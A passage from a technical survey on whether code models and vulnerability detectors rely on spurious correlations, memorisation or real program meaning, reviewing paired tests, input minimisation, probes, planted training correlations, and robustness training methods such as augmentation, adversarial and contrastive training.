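Flagging both the vulnerable and the repaired version of a function can be reasonable. Many functions are safe only because of how their callers use them, so a cautious reviewer might flag the repaired version too. Nobody measured how well people would do on these pairs.

But missing context can't be the whole explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers the models computed internally as they processed each function. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probe scored the vulnerable version higher than the repaired one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a baseline that used weighted word counts. In a ranking test on the full set of pairs, the written verdicts of six of the same models were correct 50% to 57% of the time.

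The probe had an easier task because it only had to rank two versions of a function, not decide whether a function was safe. It also seems to have learned to detect code that repairs typically add. Its median success rate fell to 55% on 125 pairs where the repair made the function shorter. An added bounds check is relevant to security, but extra checks are also a regular feature of the repaired code in the dataset. The experiment shows that the models record information that correlates with the right answer, not that they understand the flaw and fail to report it.

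A better procedure may also improve a model's results. Most published results on released sets of pairs are no higher than about 22%, but Cichoń and Dmitruk mention one system that got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right. The system uses several agents and first writes down what the code is supposed to do.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

A detector can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function in which a call to `strncpy` reads past the end of some data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but blamed a later call to `sprintf`. It also described the use of `strncpy` as good practice, so a developer who followed its report would have left the real flaw in place.

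Lu and colleagues measured how often models give a correct verdict with wrong reasoning. They asked ten models, released up to mid-2025, about 114 real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. GPT-5 compared each explanation with a description of the true cause, and its judgements agreed with human reviewers' about 95% of the time. Across two prompts, 30.3% of the correct verdicts came with wrong reasoning.

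Only 2,394 of the 4,560 verdicts (52.5%) were correct. Half the functions were vulnerable and half were repaired, so this is hardly better than guessing. Many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, so it isn't surprising that their explanations were often wrong.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether correct reasoning stays correct after meaning-preserving edits. They used 100 small artificial programs from the Juliet test suite because real projects are much harder to edit safely. They applied 26 kinds of edit, such as renaming identifiers and adding dead code, but left the lines that cause the flaw untouched. Every edited program had to compile and pass a review by two people.

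The F1-scores below count a vulnerable program as found only if the model also identifies the right cause. The guided prompt specified which type of flaw to look for.

| Model | Basic prompt, before | Basic prompt, after | Guided prompt, before | Guided prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89% | 72% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 58% | 87% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 23% | 96% | 80% |
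| Grok-4 | 69% | 24% | 93% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 24% | 51% | 58% |
| Average of all ten | 53% | 27% | 62% | 48% |

The average falls were 26.7 and 14.5 percentage points, though the paper reports them as percentages. With the basic prompt, the models lost half their original score.

On the edited programs, the guided prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 23% to 80%, so the model could usually explain the flaw when told what to look for. This means its low score with the basic prompt can't come mainly from an inability to follow the edited code. The edits may instead have led it to focus on other suspicious features. Juliet is a public test suite, so familiarity with the original programs could also have raised the models' scores on them.

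### Finding flaws in whole programs

Lu and colleagues cite work in which language models found previously unknown vulnerabilities that conventional analysis tools had missed. This doesn't contradict the weak results on the paired tests, because searching a whole program for flaws is a different task from judging one function.

In most of the paired tests, the model is given a single function and labels it vulnerable or safe. It can't look at the callers or run the program, and if it flags the repaired version, it fails the whole pair. An agent working on a complete project can read the surrounding code and try an input that should trigger the flaw. A successful attack confirms that the flaw is real, regardless of what led the agent to check for it.

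Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, ten of which contain an exploitable flaw, and a model flags 80% of both the vulnerable and the safe ones. It flags eight vulnerable functions and 792 safe ones, so its flags alone don't help tell the two apart. Now suppose an agent uses the same model, tries to exploit every flagged function, and succeeds on half of the eight vulnerable ones. It ends up with four proven vulnerabilities and no false alarms.

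Successful attacks are evidence that an agent can use its tools to work out some of a program's behaviour. They don't show how many flaws the agent missed, how much effort it spent on safe code, or whether its initial suspicions came from the program's logic or from familiar names.

Risse and colleagues suggest giving detectors the whole repository as context, or asking them to produce a test case that demonstrates the flaw. A stronger test would combine these ideas with paired versions of the code. An agent would receive the whole repository before and after a repair, and would have to demonstrate the flaw in the first version and recognise that the same attack fails in the second.

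## How can we tell whether a spurious correlation caused a failure?

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a function returns 6, but predicts 10 after someone renames the variable `total` to `vkqzrt`. The model may have learned a shortcut that links names like `total` to sums. But it may instead have recalled the original function from its training data, processed the unusual name poorly, or given a different answer by chance. Any of these could produce the same failure, so a failure after an edit is only weak evidence of a shortcut. Aditi, for example, reports how often harmless edits broke correct hardware assertions, but not what caused any particular failure.

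A failure is better evidence of a spurious correlation when the model's wrong answer follows a misleading feature. Researchers can also delete code to see how little of it the model needs. The strongest test is to change the training data, retrain the model and see whether the failure goes away.

### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | Control that separates it from a shortcut |
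|---|---|
| The model had memorised the original program | Use programs written after the model's training, or search the training data for them |
| Any unfamiliar text lowers accuracy | Compare with an equally unusual edit that doesn't point to a wrong answer |
| The edit changed the tokens | Use new names that split into the same number of tokens |
| The edited program is harder to follow | Compare with an edit that adds as much work but leaves the suspected feature alone |
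| Answers vary from run to run | Run the unedited program repeatedly and measure how often the answer changes |
| The edit changed the program's behaviour | Run both versions and recompute the right answer |

Tokenisation matters because language models read text in pieces called tokens. A common name such as `total` may be a single token, while `vkqzrt` may become several, which the model has to combine each time the name appears. With an open model, researchers can also split the original name into smaller tokens without changing the text.

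An edit can lower a model's accuracy by making a program harder to trace, even if the model doesn't rely on a spurious correlation. Suppose a model traces programs step by step and gets each step right 98% of the time. It will trace a 20-step program correctly 67% of the time (0.98^20). If an edit adds ten steps, this falls to 55% (0.98^30).

Random variation is easy to underestimate when several test items come from the same program. Aditi's 295 hardware assignments came from only 40 circuits, and a model that misreads a circuit may get several of that circuit's assignments wrong. Treating the assignments as independent would probably have made the margins of error too narrow, so Aditi calculated them by repeatedly resampling whole circuits.

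Invalid edits are a real risk too, since Hort and colleagues had to reject 23 of the 39 published edits they inspected.

### Do the errors follow the misleading feature?

Several of these controls can be combined in one experiment. Suppose a model must say whether each of 1,000 functions computes a sum, a product, a maximum or a minimum. The researchers test it with the original names, with unrelated names, and with names that suggest one particular wrong answer. Both sets of new names are equally rare and split into the same number of tokens. The results below are invented:

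| Names | Correct answers | Errors that match the misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | – |
| Unrelated | 840 | 53 of 160 |
| Misleading | 620 | 300 of 380 |

Replacing the original names with unrelated ones reduces the number of correct answers by 60. This may be because the original names were useful clues or because the new ones are confusing. Misleading names reduce the number by another 220. Unfamiliarity and tokenisation can't explain this further drop, because the unrelated and misleading names are alike in those respects.

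The last column, which gives the share of errors that match the misleading names, is more revealing. There are three possible wrong answers, so about a third of random errors should match. About a third do when the names are unrelated, but 79% do when the names are misleading.

Studies rarely have all these features. Face/Off's most informative test had only one wrong answer, so every error had to match the misleading names. Rahman and colleagues included random names, which did less damage than names from the opposite class, but their task also had only one wrong answer.

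Errors of this kind show that a model uses the names, but not where it learned to do so. A large language model could have learned what "total" means from ordinary English rather than from the code in its training data.

### Deleting code until the answer changes

Editing tests only the features that researchers already suspect. Input minimisation can reveal others by deleting parts of a program for as long as the model's answer stays the same, then showing what is left.

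The two studies below use delta debugging, a method first used to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Cut the program in half and ask the model about each half alone.
2. If either half gets the original answer, keep that half and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, cut the program into smaller parts. Try each part alone, and try the program without each part. Keep any shorter version that gets the original answer.
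4. Stop when removing any single token would change the answer.

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied this to four small models. In one example, code2vec had to name a Java method, and the deletion worked on single characters:

```java
// Original
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
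    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}

// What remained
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

Code2vec still predicted `onCreate` for the shortened version, though its confidence fell from 100% to 79%. The original body contains good evidence for this name, because a method that calls `super.onCreate` usually overrides a method with the same name in its parent class. But the shortened version calls `onCreate` on something named `s`, and nothing connects `s` with a parent class. Code2vec seems to have needed only the name of the called method, and predicting from that alone would fail whenever a method calls another for a different purpose.

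The two models that predicted method names gave the same answers after an average of 61% and 62% of the removable tokens were deleted from the code. For two others, which looked for places where a programmer had used the wrong variable, the averages were 89% and 94%. Wrong predictions did not require more code than right ones.

A minimal program shows what is enough for a model to give its answer, but a method can have more than one minimal program. For example, code2vec correctly named one method `main`. When Rabin and colleagues deleted whole grammatical units from it, only `void f(String args) {}` remained, so the parameter was enough. When they deleted single characters instead, the result kept a call to `Main` in the body. Neither result alone reveals both clues. To find out whether a model *depends* on a clue, researchers have to remove it and leave the rest of the program in place.

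### Is the flaw still there?

In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether vulnerability detectors rely on the actual flaw. They shortened each vulnerable function that a detector had flagged, making only cuts that left the prediction unchanged, then checked whether the flaw remained. If it didn't, the detector hadn't needed the flaw to flag the function.

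A detector correctly flagged an artificial function that copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. It still flagged the function after the minimiser had reduced the loop to `for (;;)` and deleted the line that does the copying. The edited code still has a bug, because the new loop would run forever, but it no longer has the buffer overflow.

Suneja and colleagues compare ordinary recall with a stricter measure:

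Signal-aware recall = flagged vulnerable functions whose shortened version keeps the flaw / all vulnerable functions

They tested three kinds of neural network on two artificial datasets and one built from real projects. The last column is calculated from the other two for each network.

| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Detections that kept the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (artificial) | 95–100% | 58–63% | 61–63% |
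| Juliet (artificial) | 99–100% | 76–77% | 77% |
| GitHub projects | 55–70% | 46–61% | 84–87% |

On s-bAbI, more than a third of the successful detections didn't need the flaw. The detectors look better on the GitHub functions, but their overall accuracy there was only 57–60%. In addition, 13% of one network's detections on the GitHub data involved functions that couldn't be shortened because the pieces wouldn't compile, and an unshortened function always keeps its flaw. Signal-aware recall can also be too high because the deletion procedure may miss the shortest program that gets the same verdict, and that program might not contain the flaw. Suneja and colleagues therefore treat signal-aware recall as an upper limit.

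The measure can also be too harsh. A detector might reasonably treat code as risky unless it contains a safety check, and deleting code can remove the check along with the flaw, so the detector would still flag what remains. Suneja and colleagues allowed only programs that compile, which rules out nonsense inputs like those Rabin and colleagues used, but a program that compiles can still be very unusual.

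The s-bAbI functions that kept their flaws were largely the same for all three networks, with an overlap of 91%. Suneja and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned the same quirks of the dataset. The deletion procedure may also have contributed to the overlap, since it tries the same cuts in the same order for every network. The experiment shows that the networks often didn't need the flaw, but it doesn't identify what they used instead.

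### Changing the training data

To test whether a correlation caused a failure, researchers can train two copies of a model on data that differ only in that correlation. The easiest way to create this difference is to plant a correlation in the training data of one copy.

Take 10,000 functions, half of them vulnerable. For the first copy, add an unused variable called `tmp_q` to 90% of the vulnerable functions and 10% of the safe ones. For the second copy, add it to half of each. Both copies see `tmp_q` in 5,000 functions, so it is equally familiar to both, but it predicts the label only for the first. A model that relied entirely on `tmp_q` would get these results:

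| Test functions that contain `tmp_q` | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% of vulnerable, 10% of safe | 90% |
| 50% of each | 50% |
| 10% of vulnerable, 90% of safe | 10% |

The second copy should score about the same on all three tests. If the first copy's accuracy falls from one test to the next and the second copy's doesn't, the planted correlation is the cause. Unfamiliar text, tokenisation and program difficulty can't explain the difference, because the tests are the same for both copies. Training each copy several times would rule out chance differences between training runs.

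A planted correlation also serves as a positive control, a case where the correct finding is known in advance. If input minimisation always removes `tmp_q` when applied to the first copy, even though the accuracy tests show that the model relies on it, the method has missed a real shortcut. Its failure to find a shortcut in another model would then be little evidence that the other model has none. Varying the share from 90% to 70% or 55% would show how weak a correlation the method can still detect.

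Planting a correlation in training data shows only that this kind of model can learn a shortcut. To test whether a model already in use has learned one from real code, where the correlations are messier, researchers have to weaken a natural correlation and retrain. Shen and colleagues did this by training CodeT5 on programs with placeholders in place of names. Misleading names then hurt the model's performance less, which is good evidence that the names in its usual training data had caused part of the problem.

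### Duplicated code

Changing the data can also show how much of a model's performance comes from memory. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) examined ten datasets and found that the share of near-duplicate files ranged from 5% to 69%. As with the vulnerability datasets, copies can end up in both the training and test sets.

Allamanis tested each model on files with no near-copy elsewhere in the data and on a test set that also included near-copies of training files. He then removed the duplicates from the training data and retrained the models.

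| Task | Test without near-copies | Test with near-copies | Trained without duplicates, test without near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion, all tokens | 49.1% | 55.1% | 49.2% |
| Code completion, identifiers only | 8.6% | 17.7% | 8.3% |
| Naming variables | 34.4% | 55.0% | 29.4% |
| Naming methods (F1) | 44.7% | 51.0% | 46.0% |

The first two columns come from the same trained model, so only the test files can explain the gap. Including near-copies in the test set doubled the model's accuracy on identifiers. Allamanis estimates that about 24% of this dataset's test files would have a near-copy in the training set if the data were split in a similar way. If those files were of ordinary length, the model must have predicted nearly half of their identifiers correctly, compared with less than 9% in new files.

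The effect grew with the size of the completion model, which fits the idea that larger models can memorise more. Allamanis recommends comparing the model with a very simple baseline, such as a program that copies its answer from the most similar training example. If the baseline does nearly as well, the benchmark may mostly reward memorisation. Putting all of a project's files in the same set, either training or test, also helps. In a large Java dataset, this reduced the share of test files with a near-copy in training from 24% to 9%.

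Duplicates don't always make a test unfair. A tool that restores names in deliberately obscured code may often be used on copies of well-known libraries, in which case recognising them is part of the task.

### Recalling one example or using a shortcut

A model may answer correctly before an edit and incorrectly after it because it recalled the particular program or because it used a general shortcut. Unlike recall, a shortcut also works on programs the model has never seen.

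| Test | If the model recalls the program | If the model relies on names |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar program, names replaced | May fail | May fail |
| Familiar program, names kept, statements reordered | May fail | Should still succeed |
| New program, accurate names | Gets no help | Gets help |
| New program, misleading names | Not misled | Errors follow the names |

A study that only renames variables in a public benchmark is running the test in the first row, which can't separate the two explanations.

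This is a problem for Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), who in *Learned or Memorized?* tried to measure memorisation in eight open models on 19 benchmarks. They edited each item with increasing strength, by renaming more variables or rewording the task description more heavily. Their "sensitivity" score is the largest fall in performance between one level of editing and the next. This measures a lack of robustness, but they treat it as a sign of memorisation because they expect a model that has memorised an item to fail abruptly after a small change, and one that has learned the general pattern to decline gradually.

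StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, while most models scored below 0.4 on most code-generation benchmarks. According to the paper, StarCoder's training data included both APPS and CodeContest, another of the benchmarks. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for the APPS score, but StarCoder's CodeContest score didn't stand out in the same way, so training on a benchmark didn't reliably produce a high score.

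Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can also come from a gap in the model's knowledge. A shortcut based on names would also produce a high score, because renaming would break it. Chance raises the score too, since taking the largest of several drops tends to pick out random fluctuations.

Low scores are just as ambiguous. On CVEFixes, a vulnerability dataset that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, every model scored below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns of vulnerability. They also suggest that a model that has seen an example very many times may still recall it after small changes, so a low score could be a sign of especially thorough memorisation. A model that gave every function the same verdict would also score 0.

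### Evidence that models represent some of a program's meaning

Shortcuts and memory don't explain everything that code models get right. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, hid the comparison operator in Java conditions and had models fill it in. They then swapped the two branches, which reverses the right operator:

```java
if (a ? b) { return true; }  else { return false; }   // ? should be ==
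if (a ? b) { return false; } else { return true; }    // ? should be !=
```

A model that always chose the commonest operator could never get both versions right.

| Model | Original | Branches swapped | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on English | 48.1% | 29.0% | 1.9% |
| CodeBERT | 84.6% | 63.7% | 59.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 88.0% | 68.3% | 65.2% |

Renaming the local variables hardly changed the last figure, which stayed at 64.6% for GraphCodeBERT.

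Ahmed and colleagues could also check for memorisation, because they had the training data. In 55% of the cases, neither the original nor the swapped condition appeared in the training data, yet the model got both right in 53% of those cases. When both conditions appeared, it got both right 85% of the time. When only the original appeared, accuracy fell from 84% on the original to 48% on the swapped version. Having seen a condition in training helped the model, but that can't account for all the correct answers.

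The result supports a slightly weaker claim than Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned a robust representation of what code computes. They searched for exact conditions, and a model can learn a common pattern without having seen a particular condition. For example, programmers often check whether a variable is null (`== null`) and then create a new object for it. A model that has learned this pattern can choose the right operator after many branch swaps without working out what the whole function does.

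More recently, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) studied the roles that variables play. A "gatherer" accumulates values, like `total` in a function that adds up a list. A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value seen so far, like `best` in a search for the largest number. Recognising these roles requires some information about how a variable's value changes.

Linear probes were trained to detect 11 roles that a variable can play in a program, using the internal values of five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The most demanding test used 1,698 pairs of programs in which an edit had removed a variable's role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs. A classifier that used only the text of the code reached 75%, and one that used only the variable's name could do no better than 50%, because the edits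 left the name unchanged.

Yet the probes labelled 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. A probe can rank a pair correctly and still mislabel the edited version. If the cut-off for "has the role" is 0.5, for example, scores of 0.9 for the original and 0.7 for the edited version put the two in the right order, but both are labelled as having the role. Vasson and colleagues had set the cut-offs on pairs of different variables, so a cut-off chosen for edited programs might have done better. The labels are also the probes' decisions, not the models' answers.

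The probes' accuracy depended on where they read the models' internal values. At one layer, they ranked 50% to 59% of pairs correctly when reading at the variable's own name, but 79% to 92% when reading at the end of the statement. This makes sense because a model that processes code from left to right often reaches the name before the code that determines the variable's role.

### Why a model may not use what it represents

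Researchers train a probe to find particular information, but the model it examines has had no such training, and its later layers may not use that information. Even if they do, a stronger clue can outweigh it. In the earlier example with 1,000 functions, the model that combined names with loops could read 90% of the loops correctly, but it relied on the name whenever the two disagreed. A probe could find the right answer inside such a model even when the model's output was wrong.

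To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can alter the internal values that carry it and see whether the output changes. Vasson and colleagues did this while three of the models wrote short Python programs. They removed internal features that were active when a variable had a particular role. In the largest model, the role disappeared from the new program in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those 131 programs passed their tests. The others might have lost the role because the intervention had damaged the model's ability to write code. Across the three models, the share of programs that lost the role and still passed their tests was not clearly higher than after removing random features.

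This doesn't prove that the models ignore variable roles, since the researchers may have altered the wrong features. Other interventions have worked better. Vasson and colleagues cite a study by Lucchetti and Guha in which changing a model's internal values restored its disrupted predictions of variable types. The model had evidently kept some useful information that its output didn't reflect.

### Is the correlation in the training data?

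A correlation can't have caused a failure unless it was in the training data. Researchers have checked the training data of several small models. Yefet and colleagues counted variable names for code2vec, Rahman and colleagues did the same for vulnerability detectors, and Ahmed and colleagues searched for exact conditions. For the large language models discussed so far, the only comparable measurement is Hooda and colleagues' count of comparison operators for StarCoder.

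Measuring the correlation between the name `get_largest` and what functions do requires counting the functions with that name and checking how many of them return the largest value. Checking a random sample would be enough. If 980 of 1,000 sampled functions returned the largest value, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. But drawing the sample requires access to the training data.

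Djiré and colleagues note that model developers often withhold details of their training data for commercial or privacy reasons. Researchers can study public code instead, but they don't know which files a developer removed, how often the rest appeared in training, or what else the developer added. A name that is reliable on GitHub may therefore be more or less reliable in the training data.

Open models don't have this problem. OpenCoder, one of the eight models in *Learned or Memorized?*, was built on a reproducible collection of 960 billion tokens, so researchers could measure a correlation in that data and compare it with the model's errors. Retraining a model on that much text without the correlation would take far more computation. Researchers could use less by continuing to train an open model on a smaller set of programs in which the correlation no longer holds, although the model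 may keep some of what it learned before.

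## Can training make models ignore irrelevant edits and notice relevant ones?

Changing the training data can reveal why a model fails, and may also fix the model. Training a model on edits that keep a program's meaning often stops it from reacting to those edits. But the model can learn to ignore an edit without learning why it is harmless, and may then ignore edits that change the program's meaning.

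### Adding edited copies

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its own examples. For code, the procedure is:

1. Take a training program and its correct answer.
2. Apply a meaning-preserving edit, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.
3. Add the edited program to the training set with the same answer.
4. Train as usual.

In *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2024) expanded the BigVul dataset with edits that preserve a function's meaning. They wrote seven rules based on how programmers' styles differ. One rule splits `x += 1` into `x = x + 1`, and another negates a condition and swaps its branches. Applying the rules wherever they fitted produced 3.2 million additional functions from the original 188,636. Training on the enlarged set raised CodeBERT's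 F1-score by 15.5% and GraphCodeBERT's by 23.6%.

Those scores measure ordinary detection, so they don't show that the detectors became robust. Each copy also keeps the original function's label. Many of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong, so making 17 copies of a mislabelled function adds 17 more wrong labels.

Augmentation is also a limited remedy for brittleness, since Risse and Böhme found that training detectors on one kind of edit mostly failed to protect them against other kinds.

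### Training against the worst edit

Augmentation picks edits without regard to the model's weaknesses. Adversarial training looks for the edit that currently hurts the model most, and trains on that one. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, express the goal as:

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ]

Here w is the model's weights, x a program, y its correct answer and L the loss. Qᵏ contains every sequence of k allowed edits, with each sequence specifying details such as the new names, and E is the average over the training data. The inner max selects the sequence that gives the highest loss for each program. The outer min adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the edited programs.

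Suppose a model's loss is 0.2 on an original program, 0.5 after renaming and 1.4 after dead code is inserted. Ordinary training uses only the original program. Augmentation adds a randomly drawn edited version. Adversarial training uses the version with the highest loss, which here is the one with dead code, and switches when another version's loss becomes the highest.

Searching for the worst edit takes a lot of computation. Eight types of edit give 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five, even before counting the possible names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore trained with one edit at a time. They also prepared the edited programs in advance, leaving a gap for the name, as in `if (false) { int ___ = 0; }`. During training, they filled the gap using a gradient step like the one in DAMP.

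The table shows F1-scores for two models that predict method names, averaged over four Java and Python datasets. Seq2seq reads code as a series of tokens, and code2seq reads paths through the syntax tree. The attacked columns show scores after a gradient-guided search made one edit to each test program.

| Training | seq2seq, unedited | seq2seq, attacked | code2seq, unedited | code2seq, attacked |
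|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3 | 19.7 | 39.4 | 22.2 |
| Augmentation with random edits | 33.7 | 23.5 | 39.6 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, gaps filled at random | 39.1 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Adversarial, gaps filled by gradient | 39.1 | 33.5 | 40.4 | 28.1 |

Augmentation helped seq2seq a little and code2seq not at all. Full adversarial training did much better. Part of seq2seq's gain under attack came from naming methods better in general, since its score on unedited programs rose by almost 6 points. But the gap between its scores on unedited and attacked programs also shrank, from 13.6 points to 5.6. For code2seq, the gap shrank only from 17.2 to 12.3. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that one edit alters many of the paths that code2seq takes as input.

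Ordinary accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset and fell by 0.1 points in the other. Training on single edits also helped against attacks that combined several edits. On one Java dataset, a five-edit attack cut the normally trained seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, and the adversarially trained model's from 37.8 to 29.7.

However, the five edits came from the same eight types as the training edits, so this experiment doesn't test protection against new types. It also includes no edits that change a program's meaning. One of the eight types inserts a `print` statement, which is harmless when the task is to name a method. A model that had learned to ignore such statements would be badly prepared to predict what the program prints.

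### Hiding the names

A more direct way to stop a model from relying on variable names is to remove them before training. A tool replaces each name with a placeholder, such as `VAR_1` for the first variable in a function and `VAR_2` for the second. Compton and colleagues tried this with code2vec in 2020 to make the model rely on the code's structure.

If a tool replaces variable names with placeholders numbered by order of appearance before every prediction, renaming a variable can't change the answer, because `total` and `x7` both become `VAR_1`. This guarantee requires no learning, but it covers only renaming. Reordering two independent declarations changes which variable comes first, so their placeholders swap and the model receives a different program.

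Hiding names also discards useful information. After Shen and colleagues trained CodeT5 on code with placeholders instead of names, it wrote worse summaries of ordinary programs. A model that can no longer use one shortcut may also learn another.

### Learning to ignore too much

Suppose a model must say whether a function counts the numbers below a limit or the numbers above it. Here is one of the training functions:

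```python
def count_below(nums, limit):
    return sum(1 for x in nums if x < limit)
```

The others are called `count_above` and contain `x > limit`. In the original training data, the names are always accurate and `x` is always on the left. Three rules therefore fit the data perfectly, but they respond differently to two edits. Mirroring turns `x < limit` into `limit > x`, which means the same thing. Reversing turns `x < limit` into `x > limit`, which changes the correct answer.

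| Rule | Unedited | Mirrored | Reversed, name kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look only at the operator: `<` is below, `>` is above | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Look only at the function's name | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Look at the operator and the order of its operands | Right | Right | Right |

A model that has learned the operator rule fails on every mirrored comparison. If its developers add a mirrored copy of each function with the original answer, the operator rule gets half of the training set wrong, and training drives the model away from it. But the name rule and the full comparison rule are both right on every example, and the name is easier to read than the full comparison.

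If the model switches to relying on the name, its robustness to mirroring rises from 0 to 100%, but its sensitivity to reversed comparisons falls from 100% to 0. Its accuracy on ordinary functions stays at 100%, so neither an ordinary benchmark nor a robustness test would reveal the problem.

If the training data also includes a reversed copy of each function, with the name unchanged and the new correct answer, the operator rule and the name rule are each right on two thirds of the data. Only the full comparison rule is right on all of it. Hiding the function names would also have ruled out the name rule in this small example, but in real programs, comments, messages and calls to other functions could provide the same cue.

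In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured a trade-off of this kind in networks that classify images of handwritten digits. A standard defence trains such a network to keep its answer whenever the pixels change by less than a fixed amount. But a change within that limit can turn one digit into another. In one of their examples, altering 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

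Tramèr and colleagues made images like this, asked 40 people to label them, and kept those in which people saw a new digit. On images with only a few altered pixels, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, while five networks built to be robust agreed 27% to 58% of the time. Another network was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change within its limit. On 50 images altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it was based on the original digit still being the right answer.

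This problem arises because the size of a pixel change is a poor guide to whether the digit has changed. A correct meaning-preserving edit always leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so the result does not transfer directly to code. It would transfer if the editing tool made mistakes. Hort and colleagues found that many published edits change behaviour by accident, and each such edit would teach the model to keep its answer when the program's behaviour has changed.

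Tramèr and colleagues identify a second cause, which applies even when the edits are correct. A dataset can contain a feature that predicts the answer and survives every training edit but is irrelevant to the real task. The function's name is such a feature in the example above. They also trained networks on digits that had been rotated and shifted, which are harmless changes. This made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

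### Pulling equivalent programs together

A code model turns a program into a vector, a list of numbers, before it produces an answer. Contrastive learning adjusts these vectors directly, usually before the model learns a particular task. ContraCode, an early contrastive method for code, trains the model to give equivalent programs similar vectors and unrelated programs dissimilar ones.

The idea is still in use for small models such as CodeBERT. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) made such models more robust in finding and classifying programs by function, while their ordinary performance stayed level or improved. The main source of the improvement was comparing each program with several equivalent versions at once during training.

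A model can tell a sorting function from a network request by vocabulary alone, so learning to separate unrelated programs doesn't require it to detect whether a comparison uses `<` or `<=`. In *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts*, Ding, Buratti and colleagues (2021) therefore also trained their model, DISCO, on programs with inserted bugs. They matched each training program x with an equivalent copy x⁺ and a buggy copy x⁻. To create the bug, a tool might delete a safety check, replace one variable with another, or change a comparison operator.

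The training loss for a program is:

Loss = −ln { e^(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σₙ [ e^(s(x, xₙ⁺)/τ) + e^(s(x, xₙ⁻)/τ) ] }

The sum covers all the programs the model processes together, including x itself. The function s measures the similarity of two vectors and has a maximum of 1. The parameter τ, which DISCO sets to 0.05, controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences.

Suppose x has similarity 0.90 to its equivalent copy and 0.20 to an unrelated program. Without a buggy copy, the loss is less than 0.000001, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from x. A buggy copy that differs from x by one token might have similarity 0.95, higher than that of the equivalent copy. Including it would raise the loss to ln(1 + e^((0.95 − 0.90)/0.05)), or about 1.31. If training then lowers the buggy copy's similarity to 0.70, the loss falls to about 0.02. Including the buggy copy therefore pushes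 the model to notice the changed token.

The measured benefit was less impressive. The table shows vulnerability detection results on Devign and on ReVeal, a dataset from Chromium and the Debian version of Linux.

| Pre-training | ReVeal, F1 | Devign, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in hidden tokens | 36.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus equivalent copies | 42.6 | 64.4 |
| The same, plus equivalent and buggy copies | 44.2 | 63.6 |

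Most of the improvement came from the equivalent copies. Adding the buggy copies raised results by 1.6 points on ReVeal and lowered them by 0.8 on Devign. Ding, Buratti and colleagues point out that ReVeal contains thousands of functions in both a faulty and a repaired version, and Devign does not. Training a model to spot small differences should therefore help more on ReVeal, but both changes are small enough to leave some doubt.

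These are also ordinary detection scores. Ding, Buratti and colleagues did not edit the test programs, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the detector ignores harmless edits or notices harmful ones. A fairer test of the method would use pairs of faulty and repaired programs and count the pairs in which the detector classifies both versions correctly.

Some of the inserted bugs may not change what the program does. For example, if the tool removes a variable's initial value but the program always assigns a new value before using the variable, the "buggy" copy behaves exactly like the original. Training then teaches the model to treat two equivalent programs as different. Running both copies on test inputs would catch some of these cases.

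Later methods use the same basic idea. *CONCORD* (2023) uses equivalent programs and buggy variants. *VISION* (2025) trains vulnerability detectors on safe functions and versions of them altered to be vulnerable, and one of its measures is accuracy on pairs.

CausalCode, the method in *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (2025), aims to reduce models' reliance on spurious correlations. It generates edited examples that break the correlations and adds a term to the training loss that favours representations which stay the same across those examples. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT reportedly became more robust than with earlier methods on four tasks: finding defects, classifying programs by function, translating code and repairing it. This result alone doesn't show how the models handle unseen types of edit, whether their ordinary accuracy fell, or whether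 they can still detect a changed operator.

### Fine-tuning larger models on edited prompts

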